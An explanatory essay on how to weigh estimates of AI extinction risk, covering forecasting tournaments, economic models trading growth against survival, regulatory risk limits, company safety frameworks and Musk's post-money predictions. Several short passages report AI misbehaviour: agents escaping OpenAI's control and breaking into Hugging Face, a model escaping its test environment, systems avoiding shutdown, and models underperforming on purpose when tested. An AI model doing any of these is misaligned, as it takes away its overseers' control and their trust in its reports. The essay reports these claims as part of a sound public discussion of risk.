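Over all the short-term questions, including those outside AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who did well on them were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. These results give little reason to think the experts were right about extinction. The surprising speed of AI is a good reason to expect powerful systems sooner, but it is weak evidence about whether such systems would kill anyone. Hinton told *Newsnight* that he used to expect powerful systems in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less.

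Field also surveyed why AI experts disagree and found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that people might be unable to control. About 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because those help with almost any goal. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

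Field's result could mean that people start to worry once they understand the arguments. It could equally mean that only worried people read them, just as the people who know the most about UFOs tend to believe in them. A single survey of 111 people can't show which. Still, the result suggests that some low estimates from AI researchers are first impressions, and that their expertise in building AI shouldn't count for much on this question.

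In October 2026, after a three-year effort (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*), a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named malicious use of AI and nuclear war as threats that could cause human extinction this century. It gave no numbers, but said the likelihood of both "remains low", according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). Euronews left that qualification out of its headline, *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026). "Low" could describe the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or the experts' 3 percent, and some people would use it for Hinton's 10 percent.

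### The case that the numbers are empty

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, would side with Ibrahim, but more bluntly. In September 2026 he said "Enough predictions" and called predictions of AI doom "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He said that he loved Hinton but that Hinton's predictions had all been wrong. In his view, the extinction figure had no basis in science or research, and coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific.

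Huang sells the chips that AI companies train their systems on, so he has an obvious interest in the matter, but he is right about where the figure comes from. Hinton has made at least one bad forecast. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals are still short of radiologists. That mistake about one profession doesn't refute his view on extinction, but it shows that knowing how neural networks work is a different skill from predicting what they will do to the world.

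The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument more carefully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They considered three possible sources of a trustworthy probability.

1. It could come from past cases. An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash because millions of similar drivers are on record.
2. It could come from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth by calculating its orbit, even if no similar asteroid has ever hit.
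3. It could come from the judgement of people who have shown that their judgement is good.

Humans have never gone extinct, and the nearest comparisons suggest very different odds. If AI is like a new and more capable species, the risk looks high, because many animals died out after people arrived. The risk looks close to zero if AI is like earlier technologies that people feared would end the world, since every one of those fears has so far been wrong. The choice of comparison more or less determines the estimate.

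AI also has nothing like orbital mechanics. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1 percent, and within days new observations had reduced it to almost zero. Both figures came from the same calculation, and the first was correct given what astronomers knew about the orbit at the time. When Hinton changes his timeframe from 30 years to ten, no calculation shows whether he has changed it too much.

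That leaves judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some people are good at forecasting, but they point out that nobody can check this for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unlikely events a 1 percent chance, another gives each a 0.1 percent chance, and none of them happens. The chance of that result is about 37 percent if the first forecaster is right and about 90 percent if the second is, so it is only weak evidence for the lower figure. If none of 500 events happened, the evidence would be strong, because those chances would be under 1 percent and about 61 percent. But nobody has 500 comparable catastrophes to practise on, and the tenfold difference between 1 and 0.1 percent is about the size of the difference between the experts and the superforecasters.

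They also worry that people will mistake a guess for a measurement if it is given as a percentage. The concern is reasonable, and there is evidence that such guesses are unreliable. Karger has described a survey in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction. The median was several percent among people who typed in a percentage, but less than one in a million among people who first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a death by lightning, and could answer in the form "one in so many". Many people who type "1" into a box seem to mean only "very unlikely". The experts in the AI Impacts survey also typed percentages, so their answers may have the same problem.

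### The case for guessing anyway

Hinton's reply to Huang was that he isn't predicting anything. He gives a number to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, according to the report of his Guardian interview in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). If somebody said that a car had a 10 percent chance of overturning, he argued, nobody would get in. He added that people don't know how serious the risk is, only that it is serious. (Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.)

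On this modest defence, "10 to 20 percent" is a way of saying "much too high" rather than an estimate, which would explain why the figure stayed the same while the event and the deadline changed. But listeners don't know that, and they assume the number comes from testing, as a driver would on hearing "10 percent" about a car.

Still, a number is easier to dispute than "not zero". On *Newsnight*, Hinton said that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1 percent. In 2025 he said that nearly all experts could agree that the chance of AI taking over was more than 1 percent and less than 99. He was probably overstating the agreement, given LeCun's views, but people can see that because he used numbers. If he had said that experts agree the risk is "real", nobody could have corrected him. The confusion over "serious possibility" that Sherman Kent found among his colleagues in 1951 lasted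 as long as it did because they had all signed the same words.

People also act on probabilities whether they state them or not. A laboratory might be able to delay a model by six months for more safety tests. Its directors would accept the delay if they thought the model had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that testing could prevent, and would refuse if they thought the chance was one in a billion. Somewhere between those figures they would change their minds. If they release the model on time, they have in effect decided that the chance is below that point, even if they refuse to discuss numbers. Their refusal only makes the decision harder for others to examine.

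We can't infer a company's beliefs directly from its conduct, though, since it may carry on only because its competitors would, or because it cares too much about money. At most, we can infer a rough limit on what its directors believe, and only if they are reasonable people with decent aims.

A rough limit on the probability is often enough to guide a decision. Bengio has said that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be "not acceptable", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. For someone with that standard, it makes no practical difference whether the estimate is 5 percent or 20 percent, or that both are guesses. The important question is whether the true figure might be closer to LeCun's. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against policies that would make sense at 10 percent but be absurd at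 0.01 percent. It is weaker against precautions that would be worth taking at either figure, and they favour such precautions themselves.

On questions that can be scored, precise forecasts have proved more accurate than rounded ones. This is evidence against a reply Ibrahim might give, that engineers shouldn't claim more precision than they have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts and rounded them into a few broad categories of the kind intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" and "very unlikely". This made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. When a superforecaster wrote 37 percent instead of "about a third", the extra digit tended to carry some information, even though it came from judgement, not a formula.

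### How far a forecasting record carries over

The superforecasters got their name from a tournament that the research arm of the American intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions about elections, wars and economies, and the organisers scored the forecasts as the outcomes became known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the winning team, found that the best 2 percent stayed good from year to year, so they weren't just lucky. Training in simple techniques, like starting from how often similar things have happened, also improved ordinary volunteers' forecasts.

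Most of those questions closed within about a year, which gave forecasters plenty of feedback and the world little time to change much. Tetlock's earlier research suggested that experts' accuracy fell towards chance at around five years. A forecast of extinction by 2100 covers a period many times longer and depends on machines that don't exist. Forecasters' favourite technique, starting from similar cases, doesn't work when people can't agree on which cases are similar. Superforecasters did badly even on the Olympiad question, which was about AI and closed after only three years.

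These forecasts are hard to score. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to confirm that Yudkowsky was right. If it survives to 2100, that will count against some forecasts much more than others. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62 percent chance of surviving AI and the experts gave it 97 percent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, which is too little to show whether 0.4 percent or 3 percent was the better estimate of the risk. Against someone who had put extinction at 95 percent, and so survival at 5 percent, the factor would be about 20.

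The tournament's organisers knew this, and for the distant questions they rewarded participants partly for predicting other participants' answers. That encourages people to think about how a careful person would reason, but also to guess the consensus, which can be wrong.

A more promising approach is to look for nearer events that would change people's minds. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), another Forecasting Research Institute project. They asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and that each side would count as evidence. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The best question they found was whether independent testers would discover that AI systems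 could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

That is a small result for a lot of effort, but the reason is informative. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer together. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that the world changes slowly and the danger was a long way off, not that powerful AI would be safe. A p(doom) alone can't distinguish that kind of sceptic from LeCun, though the two would react very differently to fast progress.

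Ibrahim is right that anybody who puts a number on extinction is guessing, and no training or tournament has changed that. But her teams are supposed to anticipate what new systems will be able to do, and they could guess about better questions. They could publish probabilities for questions that will be settled within a couple of years, such as whether a model will escape from its test environment again, or whether a novice with an AI system will complete a dangerous laboratory procedure in a controlled trial. Those would also be guesses, but by 2028 everyone could check how good they were.

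## What a risk above zero demands of those who create it

Ibrahim gave Fortune no number for the risk, but she said people should be doing everything they can both to reduce it and to use the opportunity. In her mind, the two "go hand in hand".

Customers avoid AI systems they can't trust, so companies would fix many faults even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

The two aims conflict when safety causes delays or loses customers. On 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the interview, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Most people who could have put it to good use had to wait.

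Risk and opportunity also go together in a way Ibrahim probably didn't mean, because a system that can do the work of a thousand biologists could help find cures or make a plague. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that AI seems most likely to pose an existential risk in the same cases where it could transform living standards. If he is right, the full benefit comes with danger, and somebody has to decide how much danger it is worth.

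### Why the size of the risk matters

One way to compare risks is by expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. About 8.2 billion people are alive, which gives these figures for extinction:

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 820 million |
| 1 percent | 82 million |
| 0.01 percent | 820,000 |
| One in a million | 8,200 |
| One in a billion | About 8 |

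Eighty-two million is roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. Road accidents kill 8,200 people in under three days. Every probability in the table is "not zero", so a company can't decide from that answer alone whether to close its laboratories or carry on as normal.

Expected deaths are only an average, because extinction either kills everyone or doesn't happen. Many philosophers also think the loss would be greater than the deaths alone. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have come later. On his view, every row of the table understates the loss.

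### Weighing growth against survival

Expected deaths leave out the benefits of AI. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), published in an economics journal, models the trade-off between the two. In the simplest version, a society uses advanced AI for T years. Each year, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and everyone dies with probability δ. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). The survivors then stop using AI and live at that level of consumption for good.

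Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American, because he values a year of life at around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. Another year of AI then brings an expected loss of 1 percent × 6, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10 percent, so the society should go ahead. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent and the society should never start. Jones admits that both risk figures are "completely made up". Nobody knows the real risk to within a factor of two, so it is impossible to say on these assumptions whether to go ahead.

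Even at a 1 percent risk, the society should eventually stop, because v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, rises as people get richer. Someone who already has plenty gains little from a second car and has more to lose by dying. The society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon that comes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so there is a ceiling that no amount of wealth can get past. For a 1 percent annual risk, Jones gets these results:

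| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |

Two people could agree completely about what AI will do and still disagree about whether it justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Unlike extra cars, extra years of life don't become less valuable as a person gets more of them. If AI would give 80 years to someone who has 40 left and cares only about living longer, it would be worth that person accepting up to a 50 percent chance of dying immediately. Jones finds that even cautious people could accept large risks if AI cut death rates enough. Ibrahim's hope of curing diseases is therefore a much better reason to take the risk than any promise of cheap goods.

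In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked how much risk of immediate extinction a society should accept for AI that would bring growth of 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent. In their April 2026 revision, with a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 45 percent if risk aversion is 1, 0.28 percent if it is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent if it is 2. They think 1.5 is realistic and conclude that society should refuse such AI unless it is almost completely safe.

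The two low figures depend heavily on an assumption about the value of life. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the underlying results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. With Jones's value, the same formula gives about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. That is still the most risk a society should accept in return for growth that no large economy has ever sustained, but it is far more than "almost completely safe" would allow.

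Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much society should pay to remove the risk. Even with a risk aversion of 1, it should give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They say it should pay at least 10 percent a year even on LeCun's low estimate. But they represent his view as a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and another 1 percent later, while he publicly put the risk below 0.01 percent.

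They assume in their models that a benevolent planner chooses for everyone, but they doubt the real decision will be made that way. It will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest that existential risk frightens them less than it does most people.

### Setting a limit

Regulators of dangerous industries often start with a limit on risk that applies however large the benefits are. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of accidental death. One of the working targets that followed was to keep the chance of serious core damage below about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

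Britain's Health and Safety Executive published limits on the risk from nuclear power stations in 1988. It considered an annual risk of death to a member of the public intolerable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further cuts would cost far more than they are worth.

Extinction would kill every member of the public, so the British limit is directly comparable to some of the estimates for AI. The table below converts each estimate into a rough yearly rate.

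| Estimate | Annual risk | Compared with the limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% in ten years | Over 1 in 100 | More than 100 times the limit |
| Hinton, 10% in 30 years | About 1 in 285 | 35 times |
| Tournament experts, 3% by 2100 | About 1 in 2,600 | 4 times |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 | Half |

Only the superforecasters' estimate is within the limit, and it is still about 50 times the level the regulator would call broadly acceptable. A limit designed for extinction would presumably be stricter, because humanity would survive a reactor accident and could clean up after it.

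In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that before building a superintelligence, AI companies should calculate the probability that people would lose control of it. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project. Compton later said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million.

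Compton's colleagues could use physics to calculate the risk, but AI companies have nothing comparable. Leonie Koessler and colleagues suggest a way around this in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would probably push the risk above that level, and set limits on those capabilities. Testers can measure a model's capabilities far better than the odds of a disaster. The method's weak point is estimating risk from capabilities, which still takes guesswork.

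### Precaution, and the problem of tiny chances

A precautionary approach does not require estimating the probability of harm. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Ibrahim could accept this version without changing anything she does. A stricter version, adopted in the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, requires anyone who wants to build something dangerous to show first that it is safe.

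The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution rules out every option, because doing nothing is dangerous too. Banning AI that would cure a fatal disease, for example, also leads to irreversible deaths. This is a good objection to precaution in general, but it is weaker when the risk is extinction. A cure that comes ten years late still saves everyone who falls ill afterwards, which is impossible if humanity is extinct.

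A more awkward objection applies to both strict precaution and expected loss. If any chance of a vast loss justifies action, the tiniest chances end up determining every decision. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to kill a quadrillion people by magic unless a passer-by hands over their wallet. If the passer-by thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. By this reasoning the passer-by should pay, and should also pay the next stranger who tells the same story.

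Even a tiny risk of extinction can carry a large expected loss if future generations count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that the Earth could support at least 10^16 more lives. At that figure, a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction has an expected loss of ten million lives.

The usual reply is that the estimates in dispute aren't tiny. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger's estimate is over 10 percent. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 1 in 260, and few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing.

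The reply is a sound argument against ignoring the risk altogether, but it doesn't justify every precaution, because the value of a precaution depends on how much it changes the odds. If the risk is 10 percent and a new safety test would reduce it to 9.9999 percent, the test removes only one chance in a million of extinction. That would still prevent 8,200 expected deaths, so a cheap test would be well worth running, but so small a reduction is a poor argument for shutting down an industry.

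### Whether to carry on

Companies that keep building usually argue that others would build the same thing anyway, and less carefully. That defence has other problems, and it gets weaker if the others are willing to slow down too.

Delay may also mean that more people die. Bostrom argues this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die of something, and AI might prevent or postpone many of those deaths.

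About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. By this rough estimate, a year's delay is worth it if it reduces the risk by more than 30 ÷ 82, or about 0.37 of a percentage point.

If the risk is 10 percent, the delay has to remove only about one twenty-seventh of it. If the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the delay has to remove nearly all of it. People who disagree about the probability will therefore often disagree about slowing down, even if they want the same things. (Parfit would add future generations to the sum, which makes delay look much better.)

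Bilal Chughtai thinks that the world badly needs more time. He was a research engineer at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AGI safety and alignment. He left in July 2026 and explained himself in a post on X on 14 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all," he wrote. With details from Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, his argument runs roughly as follows:

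1. AI systems have become enormously more capable since he entered the field in early 2022.
2. Researchers know very little about how to make AI systems reliably want what people want, and capabilities are improving faster than that knowledge.
3. OpenAI's agents have already escaped the company's control and broken into Hugging Face. A misaligned superintelligence that did the same could be catastrophic.
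4. At a slower pace, people could deal with new risks before they led to extreme harm.
5. Slowing down takes coordination, because the companies are in a "manic race".

The fourth step is the most disputable, because extra time helps only if somebody uses it well. Alignment researchers might learn a lot from another year with today's systems, or they might learn little until they can study dangerous ones. People who want to stop altogether, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that a slower race would be enough. Chughtai is more hopeful and said that people could still get through this safely.

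His colleague Josh Engels left DeepMind's AGI safety team at about the same time to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Engels worries most about companies using AI to build ever more capable AI before anyone knows how to do so safely. According to Kanchwala, he thinks the chance of serious harm within five years is real but hard to quantify, and high enough to be the world's most pressing problem. "Serious harm" covers much more than extinction. Still, although Engels is nearly as vague about the odds as Ibrahim, he concluded that he should change jobs.

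Many people who stayed in the industry also want a slower pace. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### What companies have done and proposed

Google DeepMind limits capabilities, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, describes "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The company tests its models for signs that they are reaching those levels and plans the safeguards in advance. The new version adds lower "tracked" levels for some dangers. It also calls for tighter security for three types of dangerous capability, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*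 (Rijo, 2026).

The company still has to decide how much risk is too much. Google DeepMind (2025) said its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which it makes itself. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new version an improvement but criticised its reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

Some of the people who make those judgements have since changed departments. Darth Sahara (2026), a writer for the Russian technology site iXBT, reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move in September from DeepMind to the division that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make them more independent of the researchers whose models they judge, but it also puts them in the part of Google that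 has to defend the company to regulators.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers independent external testing as well as the company's own. It also covers whether the model could tell it was being tested and did badly on purpose.

Hassabis wanted more outside control than this. In July 2026, while he was still chief executive, he proposed a standards body within the US government for every company that produces the most advanced models, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. He based the idea on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body that brokers fund and a government agency supervises, so the comparison doesn't make clear how independent the new regulator would be.

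Leaders of competing companies also supported a slower pace. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in advanced AI development, and Musk and Altman backed him, The Express Tribune reported. Earlier that month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, said he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If they mean it, none of them can as easily argue that the others would race ahead regardless.

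An AI company that slows down first could fall behind its competitors, so a slowdown would be easier to keep up if a government enforced it on everyone. President Trump showed little interest in doing so. He dismissed the warnings and described the industry's call for regulation as a "hoax".

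## Her disagreement with Elon Musk about the future

Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but he also expects AI to make everybody rich within about ten years. According to Fortune's headline, Ibrahim disagrees with his predictions, but her own words are milder. They would apply equally against someone who was sure Musk is wrong.

### What Musk predicted

In July 2026 Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, that money won't matter in 2036. He expects robots in the workplace to bring "amazing abundance" by then, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his reasoning that people only want money for goods and services, so nobody will need it once machines produce more of both than anyone could consume. Work would be optional, prices would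 fall, and governments would pay everyone a "universal high income". His prediction was conditional on there being no third world war, according to El Economista's *Elon Musk anticipó el fin del dinero y del trabajo*.

He hasn't always been so definite about the date. In January, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough". His model was Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after a society that has no money. In September 2026, two months after the Economist interview, he told a Chinese state broadcaster only that it was "not clear to me that money will even matter in the future". Fore (2026) adds in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future* that he has kept pushing back the timeline.

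Taken literally, the prediction conflicts with the rest of what he said. Government cheques and falling prices both involve money, and he told The Economist that he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax". He more likely means that people won't have to worry about money, much as people in rich countries pay for water without worrying about the bill. Economists call such an economy post-scarcity, because goods are so plentiful that wages and prices hardly matter.

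According to 凤凰网's *马斯克预言：2036年金钱将失去意义* (2026), Beddoes objected that people who buy shares in Musk's companies may not agree that money will lose its meaning in 2036, and Musk answered by repeating his argument about abundance. The objection was a good one, because SpaceX was worth $1.6 trillion at the time and its shareholders presumably expect money to still be useful to them later.

Royle cites two other forecasts alongside Musk's. Bezos has predicted that millions of people will be living in space by 2045. Altman says that in less than ten years, college graduates will be taking "super well-paid" jobs there.

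### What Ibrahim said about it

"But Ibrahim isn't buying it," Royle writes after listing the three predictions. Ibrahim's printed quotes don't name Musk or mention money, wages or space travel. Her closest remark is that she doesn't think anyone can "really predict what a future state looks like".

Ibrahim is making a claim about what people can know, not about what will happen. If money does stop mattering in 2036, she will not have been wrong, and if it still matters, that would do little to show she was right. Royle calls her "equally skeptical" of human extinction and of a post-scarcity paradise, which is fair if it means only that she won't predict either.

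Musk and Ibrahim also agree that AI is dangerous. At an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, Musk said AI was "most likely going to be great", but gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it "goes bad". "The chances aren't zero," he added, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*. Ibrahim used nearly the same words two years later. "Goes bad" is vaguer than extinction, but Musk had given the same range for AI ending humanity in March 2024. He told The Economist that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, and that he has decided to "look on the bright side".

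In public, Musk sounds both more frightened and more hopeful than Ibrahim. He puts numbers and dates on his hopes and fears, which she declines to do.

Musk's predicted dates have a poor record. In Riyadh he also said AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two, which meant by October 2026 at the latest. In September 2026 Shane Legg of Google DeepMind said it was still too early to declare that AGI had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Musk had expected AI to match all humans combined about three years after it matched one, so by late 2029. By July 2026 he was saying it might surpass them within five years, which allows until 2031. A two-year delay would make little difference to the overall picture, but it would matter a lot to someone planning around 2036.

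### What would have to be true for money to stop mattering

At least five things would have to hold, even on the weaker reading:

- Machines do nearly all the work that people now pay for, including building and repairing other machines.
- Energy and raw materials are cheap enough not to hold production back.
- Land is no longer scarce, or people no longer care where they live.
- People lose interest in things that only a few can have.
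- Everybody gets a generous share of the output, including those who own none of the machines.

Energy is less of an obstacle than it looks, at least for running the robots. Musk expects a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade. If each drew 500 watts on average, they would need 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the electricity the world now generates. Countries could build enough power plants to supply that, but making and powering everything the robots produced would take much more energy.

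Land is harder to make abundant. "If you want a castle, robots will build you a castle," Musk said in September. If all 8.2 billion people wanted one with a hectare of grounds, the castles would cover more than half of the Earth's land, including Antarctica. Robots could build upwards or free up fields by farming more efficiently, but they couldn't give everyone a home on the same stretch of coast.

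American household budgets suggest that when one kind of scarcity eases, people spend more on things that are still scarce. In 1901 the average family spent about 43 percent of its budget on food and 23 percent on housing. A century later it spent about 13 percent on food and 33 percent on housing. Food had become abundant by the standards of 1901, and families put much of the money they saved on it into competing for homes.

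The economist Fred Hirsch described a related problem in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on other people not having them, such as a front-row seat, a place at the most admired school or the best view in town. More production can't supply them to everyone, so a society has to ration them somehow, whether by prices, queues, lotteries or personal connections. If it gave up prices, people would worry about their place in the queue instead.

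Distribution may be the hardest condition to meet, because no machine can bring it about. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invests heavily in AI, said he would change Musk's prediction to say that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In a 2024 essay, he warned that AI could leave a small elite thriving and everyone else insecure. His worry resembles the one about gradual disempowerment, in which governments neglect citizens whose work they no longer need.

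A universal high income would depend heavily on economic growth. Paying $50,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $17 trillion, more than half of what the American economy produces. If output were ten times as large, the same payments would take about 5.5 percent of it, roughly a third of the share that Americans now spend on health care. A society that rich could easily afford the payments, but its voters would still have to get the money from whoever owned the robots.

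Musk's answer to this is that the Treasury could simply issue the cheques. When Beddoes objected that creating money without new revenue causes inflation, he replied that it wouldn't if output grew faster than the money supply, as Il Foglio (2026) reports. He is right about that. If money changes hands at a steady pace, the price level after a year is:

new prices ÷ old prices = (1 + growth of money) ÷ (1 + growth of output)

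If the government increases the money supply by 10 percent a year and output grows by 26 percent, prices fall by about 13 percent. If output grows by the usual 2 percent, prices rise by about 8 percent. The cheques would therefore cause inflation unless robots had already sped up output growth. Il Foglio makes the same complaint about the missing transition, writing that there is "no teleportation" from present-day capitalism to automated abundance.

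### How much growth that takes

Musk gave no figure for how much richer people would have to be. A tenfold rise in output per person seems a modest interpretation of "more than anyone could consume". In the United States, that would mean about $900,000 a year for each person, and people who have that much today still use money and mostly want more of it.

For output per person to rise tenfold in ten years, it has to grow by about 26 percent a year. Rich countries usually grow by about 2 percent a year or less. At 2 percent, output per person rises by 22 percent in ten years and takes 116 years to rise tenfold. China grew by about 10 percent a year in its fastest decade, which made it 2.6 times as rich, but it was catching up with countries that had already invented the technology.

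Musk's best reply is that every one of those economies was short of workers, and robots could end the shortage. People take about twenty years to raise and train, but a factory staffed by robots could make more robots, which could staff more factories. Tesla's pay package for Musk includes a goal of delivering a million humanoid robots. Going from a million to a billion takes about ten doublings, or a decade at one doubling a year. The robots would barely show up in national statistics for most of that time, since there would be only 32 million of them halfway through. Slow growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against fast growth in 2034.

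It would still be an extraordinary feat of manufacturing. The world's car industry makes about 90 million vehicles a year after more than a century of practice, and Tesla has had trouble developing its robot.

Economists who doubt that growth could reach such rates usually point to bottlenecks. If a house takes 1,000 hours of work and robots learn to do 900 of them instantly, people still have to do the other 100, perhaps inspecting the site or settling a dispute with the neighbours. The same workforce can then build ten houses in the time that one used to take. If robots do only 500 of the hours, it can build two. In general, when machines do a share s of the work instantly, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). For output to rise tenfold across the whole economy, machines would have to take over 90 percent of the work, and at 99 percent the rise would be a hundredfold. Much of the dispute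 about explosive growth is over whether there will be any work left that machines can't do.

### What economists expect, and what has happened so far

Most mainstream estimates are far below 26 percent a year. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected in September 2025 that AI would add 1.5 percent to American output by 2035. Both estimates were based mainly on lists of tasks that the language models of about 2023 seemed likely to take over. They are probably too low now that AI systems can do long projects on their own, and neither covers robots in much detail. But even multiplied by twenty, they would be far short of what Musk needs.

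The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on existential risk, also began polling a panel of AI experts in 2025. The median expert expected that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity or the car. Those inventions changed nearly everything about daily life over several decades, but people still needed wages.

Some economists take much larger changes seriously. Anton Korinek, in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects AGI to bring "unprecedented productivity gains" while reducing the role of labour. He lists inequality first among the problems this would cause, and asks which other factors of production would become more important. For instance, if labour is plentiful and land isn't, landowners could take much of the gain as rent.

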